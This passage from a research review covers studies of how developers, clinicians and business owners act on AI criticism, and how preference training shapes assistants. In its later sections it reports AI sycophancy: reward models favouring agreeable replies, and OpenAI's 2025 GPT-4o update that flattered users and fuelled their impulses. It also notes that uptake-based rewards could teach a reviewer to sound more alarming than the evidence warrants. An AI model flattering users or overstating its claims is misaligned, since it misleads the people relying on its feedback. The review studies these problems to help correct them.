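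| Outcome | Share of the 383 | Implied share of all AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Author adopted the suggestion | – | 16.6% |
| Author fixed the problem another way | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Developer said it was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| Suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| Suggestion was unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% | 13.7% |
| Developer preferred another approach | 10.2% | 8.5% |
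| Developer postponed the change | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Reason unclear | 1.0% | 0.8% |

By this calculation, developers acted on about 37% of the AI's suggestions rather than 17%, and another 38% were wrong or unnecessary. Only about 16% would be suggestions that developers postponed or rejected out of preference, where discounting is most plausible.

But the sample doesn't justify the calculation, because it includes only suggestions that drew a reply. Developers who reply have at least noticed the comment, while many of those who don't may never have read it. If only 14% of the unadopted suggestions drew replies, and developers ignored all the others, alternative fixes would make up about 3% of all AI suggestions, not 20%, and developers would have acted on about 19% in total. The broader count of related changes, 24.5%, lies between this estimate and the original one, though it also covers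 comments without replacement code.

There is no matching sample of unadopted human suggestions. Developers must sometimes also fix a problem a colleague raised without adopting the colleague's suggestion, so correcting only the AI's figure would make the gap between AI and human suggestions look too small.

These records therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from algorithm aversion. Independent experts would need to judge a random sample of the ignored comments, including those without replies, to estimate how often developers ignored good advice. Researchers would also need to show developers the same comments, labeled as coming from an AI or a person, to find out whether the source mattered.

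### Which comments developers act on

Sun and colleagues looked for features that predicted whether an author would act on a comment. The rates below are for AI comments that made a specific suggestion:

| Feature | Share acted on |
|---|---|
| Comment contained no code | 4.2% |
| More than half of the comment was code | 23.2% |
| Tool ran automatically | 9.0% |
| Developer requested the review | 14.4% |
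| Author had made more than 1,013 earlier changes to the project | 3.3% |
| Author had made 30 or fewer | 16.1% |

Developers acted on 6.5% and 19.2% of all comments from the two tools that attached comments to specific changes, compared with 0.9% and 4.2% for the two that commented on whole files. They were also somewhat more likely to act on short comments.

These patterns have obvious practical explanations. Developers can copy a snippet in seconds, and a comment placed beside a line shows them which line the tool means. But Sun and colleagues stress that these are associations, not effects. Comments with code snippets may tend to concern small faults that are easy to fix anyway. Human comments that were mostly code also did better than those with no code, at 89.9% compared with 71.2%.

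The advantage of comments on specific changes comes largely from one tool, an open-source version of CodeRabbit. Its prompt was more than 400 words long and included an instruction to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's was about two sentences long. The advantage could be due to the prompt or to the focus on specific changes.

Developers who request a review presumably want criticism and have time to deal with it, which may explain why they act on comments at a higher rate, even if requesting a review doesn't make the comments more persuasive. Only 104 of the comments came from requested reviews, and the overall difference could be due to chance, although it was significant within each of the two tools that had both requested and automatic reviews. A team could test whether requesting a review has an effect by randomly choosing which pull requests the tool reviews automatically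 and which it reviews only on request.

Experienced programmers acted on AI comments less often than newcomers did, just as more experienced conference reviewers were less likely to report revising. Experienced programmers may discount advice, but they may also make fewer real mistakes or know why the code looks odd. They also acted on human comments less often, at 60.7% compared with 80.1% for newcomers, but the 60.7% is based on only 28 comments.

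### Google's AutoCommenter

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a tool Google introduced in stages between 2022 and 2023. It used a language model to find code that broke the company's written guidelines, and linked each comment to the relevant guideline. The model could process only about 200 lines of code at once, so its results are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

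Developers' early ratings of AutoCommenter's comments were mixed, with the positive share levelling off at about 54%. Google then asked 15 other developers to judge about 370 of the rated comments without seeing the original ratings, and they found 60% useful. Some of the unhelpful comments linked to a dense page without making clear which advice applied. Others were correct but trivial, such as a complaint about a missing full stop in a note within the code.

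Google stopped the tool from citing 22 of the guidelines behind such comments and rewrote the summaries of the most common ones. The share of positive ratings rose to about 80%. Google had already blocked comments on lines that the author hadn't changed, because developers seldom act on them. Those comments would have made up 80% of the total.

Lin and colleagues tested a more general filter, a small language model trained to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best version caught 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. At the overall rejection rate of 56%, using this filter would also hide about half of the comments developers accept or discuss.

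Developers rated only 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review at Google, so Vijayvergiya and colleagues also checked what happened to the code in 6,000 cases. In half of them, the tool no longer made the same comment on the version that the author merged. The researchers inspected 40 of these cases by hand and found that the author had fixed the problem in 80%, which puts the overall rate of fixes at about 40%. Because they inspected so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 45%.

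Developers at Google acted on AI comments at rates well above those in public projects, perhaps because Google's tool commented sparingly and cited rules they had to follow anyway. Human reviewers could also back an AI comment by pressing a "Please fix" button beside it to tell the author to deal with it before merging.

Before giving AutoCommenter to everyone, Google tested it on a random half of its developers. The researchers detected no change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds of comments the reviews needed. Developers wrote code slightly faster, possibly because they looked up the guidelines less often. The experiment didn't measure whether the finished code was better.

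### Closed threads and repaired faults

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a similar tool at Beko, a multinational company. In the 10 projects using it by June 2024, GPT-4 commented on each pull request alongside human reviewers. Alenezi cites Beko's report that developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments, which looks far better than Google's 40%.

However, the two figures measure different things. On a review platform, "resolved" usually means that somebody closed the thread. A developer might do that after fixing the fault, after deciding that the comment is wrong, or just to clear the page before merging. Google's researchers looked for changes in the code itself, but their automatic check was wrong in a fifth of the cases they inspected.

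A fix can also be partial or temporary. Alenezi's function should reject zero and negative numbers, but suppose a programmer adds a check that catches only negative numbers. The function now rejects the reviewer's example of minus three, so the thread may close even though the function still accepts zero. Later, the programmer moves the check into a separate function and corrects it. Someone else then edits that function, and the program accepts zero again. Nobody has changed the line with the original comment, and the thread remains closed.

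In Alenezi's artificial code histories, rerunning the reviewer's own example on every version missed the fault in 37% of the versions that still had it. Adding two more checks reduced this to 11%. Accurate records of how comments were resolved also matter outside research, because companies such as Atlassian have used past resolutions to train AI reviewers. A tool trained on closed threads could learn to make comments that are easy to dismiss.

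### When warnings arrive

Developers ignored automated warnings long before companies used language models for code review. Facebook's Infer checks code for specific kinds of error, such as crashes and memory leaks, by working through what the program could do when it runs. In one comparison, developers fixed about 70% of the warnings that appeared as comments during code review and 0% of those they received as lists of bugs outside their normal work.

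*Continuous Reasoning*, a blog post about Infer, gives two likely reasons why developers act on warnings more often during code review than later. A developer who gets a warning about last week's code has to stop their current task and remember how the old code worked. It can also be hard to work out who should fix a bug in code that many people have edited. During review, the author is already thinking about the change and is clearly responsible for it.

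Facebook didn't randomly assign warnings to the two methods, so the lists may also have contained less urgent bugs. People also have less reason to change code that has run for months without trouble. But the difference is large, and it fits the evidence about researchers, who seldom revised papers after an unexpected email but often reported making changes when they got criticism shortly before a deadline.

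Timing may also help explain the low rates in Sun and colleagues' study. For 87% of comments from tools that reviewed whole files, nobody changed the file between the comment and the merge, compared with 8% of human comments. Many developers may have considered their work finished when the AI commented, but they could equally have had time to make changes and seen no reason to.

When Facebook made Infer public, it reported that developers had recently been fixing around 80% of the problems the tool found. That is higher than the rates for human comments in either study of public projects. Infer looked for a narrow range of serious faults, and Facebook's developers were working on their employer's apps, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Infer's fix rate shows that developers will act on most of a machine's criticism if it comes while they are still working on the code and points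 to faults they want to fix.

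## AI warnings about clinical and business plans

Criticism of a plan is most useful before anyone carries it out. A clinician, for example, can't take back a drug that the patient has swallowed. The fullest evidence about such early criticism comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, see most of its patients. Since 2024, Penda has offered them AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to comment on their notes while the patient is still at the clinic.

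### Criticism at the press of a button

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to press a button and choose one of several kinds of advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians said they used it only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but clinicians who are confident in a wrong decision will not ask for advice.

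One of the tool's options, "How's my documentation?", rated the clinician's own notes and listed their faults. In September 2024, the option's first month, clinicians chose it in about 1% of the visits in which they used the tool. They much preferred a short summary of what to do for the patient. The option was new, so this may partly reflect habit, but the Queensland students also rarely opened a panel that offered criticism.

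*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that advises clinicians. Clinicians rated 31% of the AI's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but they acted on the advice much less often. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed advice, and in 62% of them the clinician changed nothing in response.

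The physicians also checked the clinicians' original notes for risks to patients. In 118 visits, the clinician removed or reduced such a risk after the AI's advice. In another 362, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Clinicians therefore heeded about a quarter of these useful warnings. The paper reports 22%, apparently because it also counts risky visits in which the AI gave no useful warning.

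The AI's own advice was potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these (58%) it appeared in the clinician's final notes. When Agweyu and colleagues checked the most serious cases, they found that most involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a mistaken treatment already in the notes. A clinician who leaves that treatment in place appears to have followed harmful advice, but has received no criticism to act on. The contrast between 22% and 58% may therefore mostly reflect how much easier it is to keep a plan than to change it, rather than a preference for bad advice.

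### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. The clinician types the patient's complaint into the electronic record as usual. When they move on to another part of the record, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o, together with a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of problems of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. The software repeats this after the clinician fills in the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications.

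| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which opens the comment | Nothing; reading it is optional |
| Red | A serious risk to the patient | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can leave the plan as it is or change it. If they change it, the software checks the new version and shows a new colour. In one example, a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription after a red warning.

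Penda had first tried checking the notes only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward, so the warning had to come a few minutes earlier. Similarly, developers fix more faults when a warning arrives during code review. Penda also had to make the tool less strict. In early tests, red warnings about missing details of the patient's history appeared so often that clinicians would have had to change their whole way of taking notes to act on them all.

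### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this version that Penda and OpenAI ran together. Employees of both companies helped write the paper, and OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded the colours without showing them. The researchers could compare about 39,600 visits across the two groups.

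A panel of 108 physicians then judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After an introductory month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

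The physicians saw only the notes, which is a weakness because the tool also led clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Pairs of physicians who judged the same visit also agreed only modestly more than chance would predict on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, but favouring longer notes could create a false one.

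Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The gap was largest in visits where the software had checked the notes many times.

### Unheeded red warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. At first, it was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group saw the warnings, so showing them had almost no effect. Korom and colleagues report that Penda reviewed the red warnings and found most of them to be of high quality, which made the lack of response worrying.

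Penda then started coaching clinicians. A respected colleague at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and staff discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left. Managers asked them to write the notes during the visit, since a warning is of little use once the patient has collected the medicine. Managers also told each clinician how often their visits ended in red and how this compared with their colleagues' rates, and many were surprised by their ranking. By the end of the study, 20% of visits with clinicians who had the tool ended in red, compared with 40% of visits with the other clinicians.

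The coaching may not explain all of this. Penda also repaired the tool during the first month, when responses were slow and red warnings did not always appear. Nobody randomly assigned the coaching, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the repairs or of growing familiarity with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for that difference, so chance could also explain part of it.

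Ranking clinicians might have discouraged them from following the tool, because the freelancers in Almog's experiment followed an AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it. But Penda's managers presented following the tool as a sign of good practice, which may have removed that reluctance. The typical clinician improved, but the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end.

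A target like this also rewards clinicians for giving in to a mistaken warning, or for rewording their notes until the colour changes. One clinician complained that the tool still showed red for injected drugs after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. The physicians' ratings suggest that the colours were informative but far from perfect. They found clinically meaningful treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment plan ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. The colours for the choice of tests were unrelated to the physicians' judgements.

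Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid triggering warnings. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write notes that the software is less likely to flag. The students who improved their essays with AI feedback wrote no better without it, which is a reason not to assume that the clinicians became better at their work. Penda could test whether they did by switching off the tool for some experienced users and having physicians judge their care.

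Korom and colleagues report two deaths, one in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died. The software was running silently and had produced several red warnings that the heart and lungs needed closer examination. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. Several red warnings had recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the case occurred early in the first month, when red warnings were not reliably visible and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. The researchers describe both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. They found no case in which its advice actively caused harm.

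Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a phone call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a later trial that tested whether the tool helps patients. Most of the researchers were from outside Penda and OpenAI, though two held stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

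The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without AI Consult. This design, called a cluster-randomised trial, prevents clinicians from applying what they learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group. The clinicians saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later without knowing which group each had been in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, meaning the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

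The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. For example, if half of the treatment plans written without the tool met a certain standard, about 63% of those written with it would.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment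 fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. Even after the adjustment, the trial did not detect an effect on patients.

### How clinicians responded in the trial

The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

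Unlike the records of AI code review, this study includes independent experts' judgments of both the advice and the clinician's response. The experts considered the response justified in only 28.4% of cases. If they approved of every response that followed the advice fully, they approved of only 89 of the other 805, or 11%. This is some of the clearest evidence that people discount an AI's criticism of their work. However, the experts worked from written records, and a clinician in the room may know that a drug is out of stock or that the patient can't afford a test.

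Partial responses were the most common, and they are hard to interpret. A clinician who orders the recommended test but keeps the antibiotic may have weighed the two suggestions separately, or may have done just enough to get past the pop-up. The trial added no coaching or incentives, so clinicians were largely free to respond as they liked.

### Better plans without a measured benefit

The main reason patients did no better, even if clinicians wrote better treatment plans, may be that treatment seldom failed in either group. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall by 13% of 2.0%, or about 2.5 per 1,000 patients. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of about 10 per 1,000, because the researchers had planned for the tool to halve the failure rate. With the same assumptions about clustering,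 detecting a fall of 2.5 per 1,000 would take roughly 140,000 patients.

The trial's best estimate was a larger fall, of 5 failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A fall of that size would be possible if the tool mostly prevented the more serious errors, and it would be worthwhile for a tool that costs about four US cents per patient. But the data are also compatible with no benefit.

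Some good decisions would not affect treatment failure. Most patients with a minor infection recover within two weeks with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Leaving it out saves them money and slows the spread of drug resistance, but a phone call on day 14 would not detect either benefit. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes that would occur years after the trial ended.

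Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed moderate improvements. Still, if clinicians had changed many important decisions, at least one of these measures would probably have shown a difference.

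The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network of clinics, where clinicians had been able to use the button version the year before. Clinicians assigned to work without the tool may have kept habits they had learned from it, or picked them up from colleagues.

### Advice to small businesses

Most of the red warnings at Penda were sound, so clinicians would usually have done better to follow more of them. Business owners have a harder choice, because there is no national guideline on whether a food stall should cut its prices. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) and randomly gave about half of them an AI mentor. Those with the mentor could ask it questions on WhatsApp, and GPT-4 answered each one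 with three to five suggestions. The others received a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned using.

Over the next two months, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on average owner-reported revenue and profits. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those above it may have done over 15% better. After correcting for the number of tests, Otis and colleagues report stronger evidence in their appendix for the harm (p = 0.02) than for the benefit (p = 0.09).

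Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the two groups chose different ones. Weaker owners were especially likely to lower their prices and spend more on advertising, which can reduce income and raise costs if customers are staying away for another reason. Stronger owners more often chose changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that was in demand.

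However, this explanation for the split comes from an exploratory analysis of the owners' messages and survey answers. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues suggested instead that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out the better ideas, since buying new stock requires savings, unlike lowering a price.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that there is some evidence that human coaches can help. Penda's coaches mostly encouraged clinicians to act on warnings, but weaker business owners may have needed coaches to help them turn suggestions down.

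### Criticism of business plans

The AI mentor gave advice when owners asked for it and did not set out to criticise their plans. One owner of a motorcycle-parts shop told the mentor that customers were drifting away to competitors with the same prices and quality. If that owner decided to offer a discount, an adviser might suggest ways to promote it, while a critic would point out that price probably wasn't the problem. The experiment can't show whether the owner would have listened to that criticism.

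Direct evidence on this kind of criticism seems limited. The closest recent trial is reported in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the Network for Teaching Entrepreneurship. Students on the network's summer programmes practised business scenarios with simulated AI classmates that challenged them, and later scored higher on their business plans than students who had access to standard AI tools. But the students were practising skills rather than responding to criticism of a plan, and a higher score doesn't mean that the business would make more money. Neither this trial nor the one with Kenyan business owners tested how people respond when an AI criticises a forecast or a personal plan, such as a decision to change careers.

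Researchers could study business plans by borrowing Penda's method of recording warnings without showing them. Owners would write down the next change they planned to make, an AI would comment on every plan, and a random half of the owners would see the comments. Among owners whose plans drew the same warning, researchers could compare those who saw it with those who didn't. This would show how often seeing the warning led owners to drop or revise the plan, and whether they earned more as a result. Measuring the effect on earnings would require a large sample because small businesses' profits vary so much. In Otis and colleagues' sample, monthly profits averaged 19,550 Kenyan shillings with a standard deviation of 23,420. With a single survey, researchers would need about 4,500 owners for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in profits, though repeated surveys would reduce that number.

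## Training assistants to give criticism that improves the work

A study would need thousands of business owners to show whether criticism of their plans raises their profits. Developers face a similar difficulty when they train an assistant, because training requires a score for every reply. The obvious basis for that score is the quality of the user's finished work, but measuring it is slow and expensive. Developers have therefore relied heavily on whether people like the reply, which they can find out in seconds.

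### How preference training works

An assistant starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers usually train it first on examples of good replies, then on people's preferences between two replies to the same request. Another model, called a reward model, learns to score replies to predict these preferences. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

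Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores. If replies A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance. Turning the formula around gives the difference in scores that a given pattern of choices implies:

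*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose the graduate student asks about the bus-lane essay. One reply calls the argument convincing, and the other points out that deaths fell just as fast in neighbouring towns. If raters choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, its reward advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This figure doesn't depend on why they chose it. Some raters may have enjoyed the praise, and others may not have known about the neighbouring towns.

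Training can turn a modest majority like this into nearly uniform behaviour. Developers often penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting behaviour, and the strength of the penalty is usually written as β. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting odds of the flattering reply by e^(0.41/β). If the assistant initially gave the two replies equally often, it would flatter 60% of the time with β at 1, but 98% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and replies differ in many other ways, but an assistant can still end up flattering users far more consistently than the raters chose flattery.

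### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta changed their feedback on a piece depending on what users said about it. They asked each assistant to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes neutrally and sometimes adding that the user liked, disliked, had written or had not written the piece. Feedback on the same piece was generally more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

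The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and tested how well the features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature moved a reply's chance of being chosen more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, so the raters weren't only rewarding agreement.

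Sycophantic feedback increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model. But it was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

Another of their tests suggests that an assistant loses much less reward for criticising people when it explains its reasons. The researchers wrote 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, although it scored lower almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts.

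These assistants are now several generations old, and newer work complicates the explanation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examined comparisons from three collections of human preferences. For each pair, they measured whether the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the other. The last column below leaves out the ties:

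| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable reply won, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

HH-RLHF is the collection Sharma and colleagues analysed. In two of the three collections, people's choices come close to the 60% in the bus-lane example. But agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, and many of the users were right. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 15.1 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot Arena.

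When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries and aimed to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge. Even if raters do not intend to reward agreement itself, agreement will usually earn a reward when most users in the data are right, and the assistant may then go on agreeing when a user is wrong.

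Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't automatically solve this. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scoring guides that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the guides played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the result shows only that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy.

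Giving the assistant information about its user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An assistant that remembers how strongly the student believes in bus lanes may therefore give less candid criticism than one with no information about the student.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Because of this, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according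 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

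The tests before release also relied partly on approval. OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. A developer who rewards approval in training needs to test for something else, because a test of approval only shows whether the training increased approval.

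OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process, but the incentive for sycophancy remains. Participants in the 2026 experiment by Naveed and Fain rated the candid version of an assistant lower. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini in that experiment agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8% for the candid version.

### Written rules about honest feedback

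OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that with the February 2025 version OpenAI was aiming for a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". In its account of the rollback, OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy.

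OpenAI published that version about two months before the sycophantic update, so the rule alone didn't prevent the problem. A written rule affects an assistant only through the examples, reward signals and tests that developers build from it. OpenAI has since released a set of tests that measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, including its defaults on honesty. Such tests can show whether an assistant mentions the main fault in an essay, but developers need a different signal to learn whether the student understands the criticism or writes a better essay as a result.

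### Rewarding comments that people act on

One alternative is to learn from what people do with criticism. Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, has done this with its AI code reviewer. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, describe how it works:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a proposed code change, with Atlassian's review guidelines, and drafts comments.
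2. GPT-4o-mini removes comments that don't fit the code.
3. A much smaller language model, ModernBERT, estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to a change, and the tool posts only those that score highly enough.

Atlassian trained only the model in the third step, using more than 50,000 of the tool's earlier comments, each labeled with whether the programmer then changed the code. By July 2025, programmers at Atlassian resolved 38.7% of the tool's comments and 44.45% of those from human reviewers. This gap is much smaller than in public projects, though Atlassian's programmers were using their employer's product.

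With the filter, programmers saw only about two of the tool's comments per pull request. The filter also needs regular retraining. In an undated blog post, Atlassian reports that the resolution rate fell from about 40% to 33% when the company extended the tool from a limited set of projects to all of them. The rate recovered after Atlassian retrained the filter on comments from the wider set of projects.

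But the filter learns from a crude label. Atlassian counted a comment as successful if the programmer later changed the line it referred to, and Alenezi's examples show that a changed line can still contain the fault. Programmers also change many lines for reasons unrelated to the comment. For example, a comment that a function looks unfinished would often count as successful because the programmer would probably have finished the function anyway.

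The version in the blog post also used only the text of each comment, not the code. If the tool wrote "this value could be missing" about two functions, the filter would give both comments the same score, even if the value could be missing in only one of them. The filter can learn what kinds of comments programmers tend to act on, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true. This may be why it kept working when Atlassian replaced the model that wrote the comments. Atlassian was considering giving the filter information about the code too.

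A reward for uptake also favours comments about faults that are easy to fix. In another post, Atlassian reports that programmers resolved between 36% and 43% of the tool's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but a smaller share of those about design, which often call for broader changes or more discussion. A filter that maximises uptake will therefore tend to hide comments about design, even though a bad design may do a team far more harm than an unclear variable name. The same filter applied to essays would probably keep a note about page numbers and drop the point about the neighbouring towns.

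One safeguard in Atlassian's method is that the filter can only choose among comments that another model has already written. If developers used uptake to train the model that writes the comments, that model could also learn to sound more certain or more alarming than the evidence justifies.

A separate accuracy check would help, since invalid comments are a leading reason programmers reject AI criticism. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check whether the code supports every claim in a comment. In one example of an unsupported comment, an AI reviewer warned about a database attack when the change didn't touch any database queries. About 85% of the comments that the best version of the check flagged were unsupported (precision), and it caught about 85% of all unsupported comments (recall). Each assessment cost less than one US cent on average.

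The check's verdicts matched programmers' ratings of the comments only up to 67% of the time. Some of the mismatch must come from errors in the check. It can misjudge a valid comment that depends on code elsewhere in the program, because it looks for support only in the proposed change. But programmers can also dislike an accurate comment or find an inaccurate one useful. One Atlassian engineer wrote of a comment, "Good suggestion. Incorrect. But highlighted something worth commenting in the code itself."

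### Rewarding better revisions by simulated students

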